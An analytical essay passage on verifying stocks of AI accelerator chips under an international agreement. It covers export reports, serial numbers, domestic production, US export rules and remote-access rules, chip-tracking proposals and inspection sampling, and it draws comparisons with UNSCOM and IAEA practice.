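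The buyer's owners may be from a third country. A CBS News investigation found that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Nvidia's invoice for those chips might accurately name an American buyer. To learn who had used the chips, inspectors would need the lease and the data centre's customer accounts, which the chips' manufacturer does not have.

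### Older chips and domestic production

The invented balance also left out accelerators that the country already had before the supplier records began, and any that it made itself. A fuller version would be:

*Unaccounted for = older stock + foreign supply + domestic production − retired or re-exported − found*

Older chips become harder to document every year. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so under a five-year retention rule sellers could already have discarded the earliest records. Many of the chips have probably changed hands. An agreement could start with a declared inventory, but inspectors would have trouble checking whether it was complete, and a government that expected an agreement could hide some chips in advance.

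Domestic production is a bigger problem because it can continue after the agreement begins. Foreign suppliers cannot report it, just as they could not report Iraq's home-made growth media. Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of accelerators. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. This is only about 1 to 2 per cent of estimated US production, but the two ends of the range differ by 98,000 chips, more than twice the gap in the invented balance. A B300 is also considerably faster than an H100.

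Suppose that the invented country also has 200,000 older accelerators and has made 150,000 of its own. Inspectors know the foreign supply to within 10,000, the older stock to within 20,000 and domestic production to within 30,000. If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

*√(10,000² + 20,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 37,000*

A gap of 45,000 would then be only slightly larger than the typical error, so error alone could easily explain it. Even if the gap were zero, 37,000 chips could just as easily be hidden. Perfect records from every foreign supplier would reduce the combined error only to about 36,000, because most of the uncertainty would come from the other two figures. To reduce it much further, inspectors would need production records from the country's own chip factories, and the government they were checking could control those records.

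## Export reports for AI hardware

Governments that want an inspectorate to receive sellers' records of AI accelerators could start from the export reports in the Additional Protocol, but those reports would be of little use for chips without changes. They can arrive almost five months after a shipment, by which time a smuggler could have resold the servers twice. They also cover only the first export and do not have to name the buyer.

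### What each report would have to specify

A reporting duty needs a definition of the goods that a shipping clerk can apply. US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, which is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

*1,000 × 16 = 16,000*

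A minimum shipment size for reports would reduce paperwork, but buyers could avoid it by splitting their orders between sellers, as they can with the 30-tonne threshold for graphite. Sellers could instead list every covered chip, however small the order. UNSCOM's clerks had to type its notices into a database, but a chip company can send a file with a million serial numbers as easily as a file with ten. Governments could require advance notice only for large orders, which inspectors might want to see arrive.

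An accelerator may cross several borders before anyone uses it. Suppose 8,000 chips leave a factory for a packaging plant abroad, go on to a server assembler in a third country and end up with a buyer in a fourth. If all three exporters report 8,000 chips, the reports add up to 24,000. Inspectors can avoid this double counting by counting chips and treating servers as containers. The assembler would list the chips in each server, and repair companies would report replacements.

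Sellers know the most about individual sales but could leave some out of their reports. If contract manufacturers also reported how many working chips they had made for each designer, inspectors could detect a missing batch. US law already gives these manufacturers some responsibility for their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies.

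Reports would normally go through the exporter's government, which can compare them with customs and licensing records. Sellers should also send a copy straight to the inspectorate. In Iraq, UNSCOM found that someone had altered accurate figures from factories before they reached the inspectors.

The buyer may be a broker, so a useful report would also give the data centre's address, operator, ultimate owner and available electricity. Inspectors could use the electricity figure to spot a customer that had ordered more servers than it could run. Later owners would have to report before they sold the chips, moved them to another site or sent them abroad.

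The importing government would automatically receive a copy of each report and have to confirm that the shipment arrived. Under the Additional Protocol, it has to confirm arrival only if the IAEA asks. Malaysia's recent experience shows why automatic copies would help. On 1 December 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States which companies were importing Nvidia's advanced chips. Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of these companies and were struggling to enforce the American rules, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

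For rented computing, the data centre's operator needs to file a separate report listing each large customer and the chip-hours it used. Cloud companies already record this for billing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable now but notes that each company has only its own. An inspectorate that received every company's records could add up a customer's rentals across companies.

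Together, these reports would contain the industry's customer lists, delivery schedules and site addresses, which would interest competitors and military planners. Sellers could leave out prices, because inspectors do not need them to count chips. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that companies submit hardware inventories privately, as states do with their declarations to the IAEA. The inspectorate could also store customers' names separately from the serial numbers and look up a name only when two reports disagreed.

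### A shipment of 1,000 chips

In an invented case, a company in Northland sells servers to a cloud company in Southland and files this report:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report number | N-0412 |
| Seller | Alder Systems, Northland |
| Goods | 125 servers containing 1,000 accelerators |
| Performance | 16,000 per chip, 16 million in total |
| Serial numbers | Attached file listing each server and its eight chips |
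| Buyer and ultimate owner | Pell Cloud, owned by Pell Holdings, both of Southland |
| Site | Pell's data centre, with 2 megawatts available |
| Use | Rental to other companies |
| Route | By air, through Midland |
| Dispatch and arrival | 3 March and 6 March |

The inspectorate first checks whether the site could run the machines. The chips draw up to 700 watts each, or 0.7 megawatts in total before cooling, so 2 megawatts is plausible. On 20 March Southland confirms the arrival of 120 servers with 960 chips. The inspectorate can identify the five missing servers from the serial numbers.

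The airline's records show all 125 servers on the second flight, so the five probably reached Southland. Pell says that three failed their first tests and went back to Alder under warranty. Alder finds them in its repair workshop, which accounts for 24 of the 40 chips. Pell says that it sold the other two servers to a broker in Midland and did not realise it had to report the sale. Pell produces an invoice, but the broker's address is a mail-forwarding office.

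Inspectors visit Pell's data centre, start up a random sample of the servers and find that the serial numbers stored in the hardware match the file. They also ask Alder to watch for the 16 missing chips in repair requests. The case remains unresolved for now, but if one of the chips comes in from another country, the inspectors will know where to enquire next.

Sixteen chips are too few to matter by themselves, but they are 1.6 per cent of the shipment. If the same share of a million chips disappeared, 16,000 would be missing, about twice as many as a year-long hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations would need.

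Under the Additional Protocol's rules, Northland's report might not have arrived until late May, and without serial numbers nobody could have told the repaired servers from the resold ones.

### American rules in force

The United States has gone furthest in making companies account for AI chips, but its rules are export controls. They restrict who may buy the chips, and the information goes to the US government. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for certain sales to China, which the bureau had previously presumed it would refuse. One condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. Applying that limit requires counting domestic sales as well as exports.

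A broader rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Exporters do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This reporting requirement is the closest thing in current law to an export report for AI chips, but it covers only some buyers in five countries.

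The same rule covers rented computing. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was outside its export rules. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones:

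*12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s*

At 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s running for a year perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ that Anthropic recommends as a threshold for regulating large developers. A customer could rent slightly fewer than 750 at each of a dozen unconnected data centres and perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. It would struggle to use them all for a single training run without linking the sites, and linking them could bring them under the rule. But it could run many smaller experiments, and no single operator would know the total.

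The rule also applies to the chips after the first sale. If a data centre begins to rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original export. Any agreement would need a similar provision, because a report filed at the time of sale cannot cover customers the data centre takes on later.

### Bills, voluntary tracking and treaty proposals

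Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. None was law yet. The most relevant, the Chip Security Act, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, which could include "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, or the owner can move things before the auditors come. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged swapping of serial-number stickers before a US inspection supports the objection.

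Another option is to have chips respond to signals from servers at known locations. Light in optical fibre travels about 125 miles in a millisecond, so if a server receives a chip's reply within a third of a millisecond of sending the signal, the chip must be within about 20 miles of it. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member of the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

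Nvidia has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, as *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported on 30 November. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and cites an estimate that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not always whether it is in Malaysia or Singapore, because only a narrow strait separates the two.

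Nvidia also asks these cloud companies for customer lists before it allocates chips, according to a report in The Information summarised by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. As the world's leading seller, Nvidia may therefore soon hold much of the information an inspectorate would want. But it can change its policy at any time and has no duty to share the information internationally.

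| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips | US law | US government |
| Licences for rented computing; reports on some exports to five countries | US law since 19 November | US government |
| Chip Security Act | Bill | US government |
| Nvidia's tracking software and customer lists | Company policy | Nvidia; US government in audits |
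| Chip registries, hardware inventories and a chip treaty | Researchers' proposals | In some versions, a new international body |

No international body receives reports under any of these measures. The proposals Ansari surveys include a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an international AI agency, and a system for pausing AI development that would use chip registries. Krawec discusses three IAEA methods in detail and rates compulsory hardware inventories the least feasible, because nobody has the authority to demand them.

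Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argues that national export controls are a chance to test methods that could later serve international AI agreements. Avellar also warns that the Bureau has a small budget and outdated technology, and suggests accrediting private auditors to do some of the checking. Under an international agreement, the importing countries would have to accept those auditors too.

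### Keeping the list up to date

An equipment list can become badly outdated when amending it requires broad political agreement, as Annex II did, and chips change faster than centrifuges. The next table compares three generations of Nvidia accelerators, using the approximate speeds implied by Epoch AI's figures.

| Chip | Introduced | Speed compared with an H100 | H100-equivalents in 100 chips | Chips needed to match 750 H100s |
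|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | One third | 33 | 2,250 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 100 | 750 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.5 | 250 | 300 |

A fixed list can work for several generations of chips if it defines them by performance. An agreement written in 2020 that covered every chip at least as fast as an A100 would have included the later H100 and B200 without amendment, while one that listed chips by name would have missed both. If the agreement had exempted shipments of up to 100 chips, the largest exempt shipment would have contained 7.5 times as much computing power by 2024 as in 2020.

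Even a good performance threshold would eventually need revision, because it would start to cover ordinary graphics cards and inspectors would receive too many irrelevant reports. Manufacturers can also design around the chosen measure. The American controls of October 2022 were based on both a chip's performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, and Nvidia responded by selling versions in China with slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap from November 2023, 13 months after the original controls. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) made further changes, and the Bureau has revised its chip rules several times since.

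One government can act this quickly because it does not need anyone else's consent. The IAEA committee that considered a review of the annexes met for two years without agreeing on anything, and in two years Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100. The best compromise is probably to put a performance threshold in the treaty and let an expert body change the threshold or how it is measured. The body's decisions could take effect after, say, 60 days unless a third of the members objected.

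New designs could count as covered until the expert body decided otherwise. The US Bureau of Industry and Security uses a similar presumption for chip factories, which must treat certain advanced chips as controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. One way to show this has been to work with a designer that a US government committee has approved (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

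Importing countries might fear that experts from exporting countries would use such a body against them. The treaty could give importers and exporters equal numbers of seats. It could also let the experts change only what members report, and leave any limits on how many chips members may own to governments.

### Distrust of exporters' records

American companies design most accelerators, and the main contract manufacturers and equipment makers are in Taiwan and other places friendly to the United States, so China has good reason to be suspicious of their records. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes China's angry response to the three chip bills. If the same American agency that blocks sales to China also supplied the figures for judging China's honesty, Beijing might expect it to inflate them. In the invented balance, 50,000 fictitious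 deliveries would raise the gap from 45,000 missing chips to 95,000.

Serial numbers are the best defence against invented deliveries. To invent those deliveries, an exporter would need 50,000 credible serial numbers, with matching payment and freight records from other companies. If it used the serial numbers of real chips, inspectors might find those chips in somebody else's data centre. The importing government should have the right to challenge any reported delivery and have the inspectorate examine the seller's books.

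Accurate records would also protect importers from false accusations. Most of the supplier governments' replies about missiles, for example, supported Iraq's account. China could likewise use a complete set of sellers' records to rebut an exaggerated estimate of smuggling.

Even so, China is unlikely to open its data centres to inspectors in response to American invoices unless the United States accepts the same treatment. Both governments could declare their accelerators on the same day, before either sees the other's declaration or the inspectorate's supplier data. Otherwise, a government that had seen the inspectors' figures could fit its declaration to them, as UNSCOM suspected Iraq of doing in 1995.

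Taiwan presents a further difficulty because its factories make most of the world's advanced accelerators, but it is not a member of the United Nations and China does not recognise its government. The IAEA has nevertheless applied safeguards in Taiwan for decades, so a similar arrangement for chip factories seems possible.

### Chips kept at home

Export reports don't cover goods that a country makes and keeps. This is less of a problem for American chips because most of them are made in Taiwan. If Taiwanese manufacturers reported every shipment, their records would include chips for American data centres. The gap will widen as factories in the United States make more of these chips, and it already exists for the accelerators that Chinese factories make for Huawei.

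Domestic production reports would have to fill it. Each chip factory could report how many covered chips it started, how many worked, how many it scrapped and where the rest went. Inspectors could test these figures against foreign suppliers' records of the materials and components. Accelerators need stacks of high-bandwidth memory, for example. If a country had imported 2.4 million stacks, had none in store and used eight in each accelerator, it could have made no more than 300,000:

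*2,400,000 ÷ 8 = 300,000*

UNMOVIC used growth media in the same way to cap its estimate of Iraq's botulinum toxin. The method fails once a country makes its own memory, so inspectors would also need access to that country's memory factories.

A 2023 US executive order required reports on domestic computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had fast internal connections, according to Ansari. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reaching that threshold would take 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, about three times as many as a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy for 90 days. The order was a useful precedent for collecting such reports, but an agreement would need a much lower threshold.

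Inspectors could then visit a random sample of the declared sites. Suppose a country declares 200 data centres and falsifies the inventories of 10. With 20 visits, inspectors have a 66 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the 10, and with 40 visits a 90 per cent chance. If only one inventory is false, 40 visits give them a 20 per cent chance of choosing that site. These figures assume that inspectors recognise any false inventory they check. Sampling declared sites cannot reveal undeclared ones, so inspectors would still need sellers' records, power data or a tip to find those.

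### Agreement without compulsion

The Security Council can't impose a system like the one in Iraq on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions. Both countries would have to agree to report, and either could stop reporting.

Governments can use access to chips to put pressure on other countries. Under the November rule, exporters can sell to some buyers without a license if they report the sales, and governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and tighter export controls. Members of an agreement could similarly sell accelerators only to countries that confirmed their imports. This would work as long as those countries had no other good source of chips. Ansari argues that the period in which chip production is concentrated enough for such controls is ending, while meters built into chips would take years to develop and several more to become widespread.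 Sales reports need no new hardware, so governments could start collecting them much sooner.

For the two main AI powers, the pressure to report would have to come from reciprocity. Each would report to get the other's reports, and the arrangement would collapse if either concluded that it was giving more than it received. Reciprocity is weaker than the compulsion Iraq faced, but most countries that accepted the Additional Protocol did so without any threat of force.

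Military data centres would be especially hard to include. Both powers would probably demand an exclusion like the one for national security sites in the American Additional Protocol. They could keep inspectors out of such sites but still count and limit the chips delivered there. If a country with a million accelerators were limited to 30,000 H100s at these sites, those chips would be slightly too few to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but they could finish it in a little over three months.
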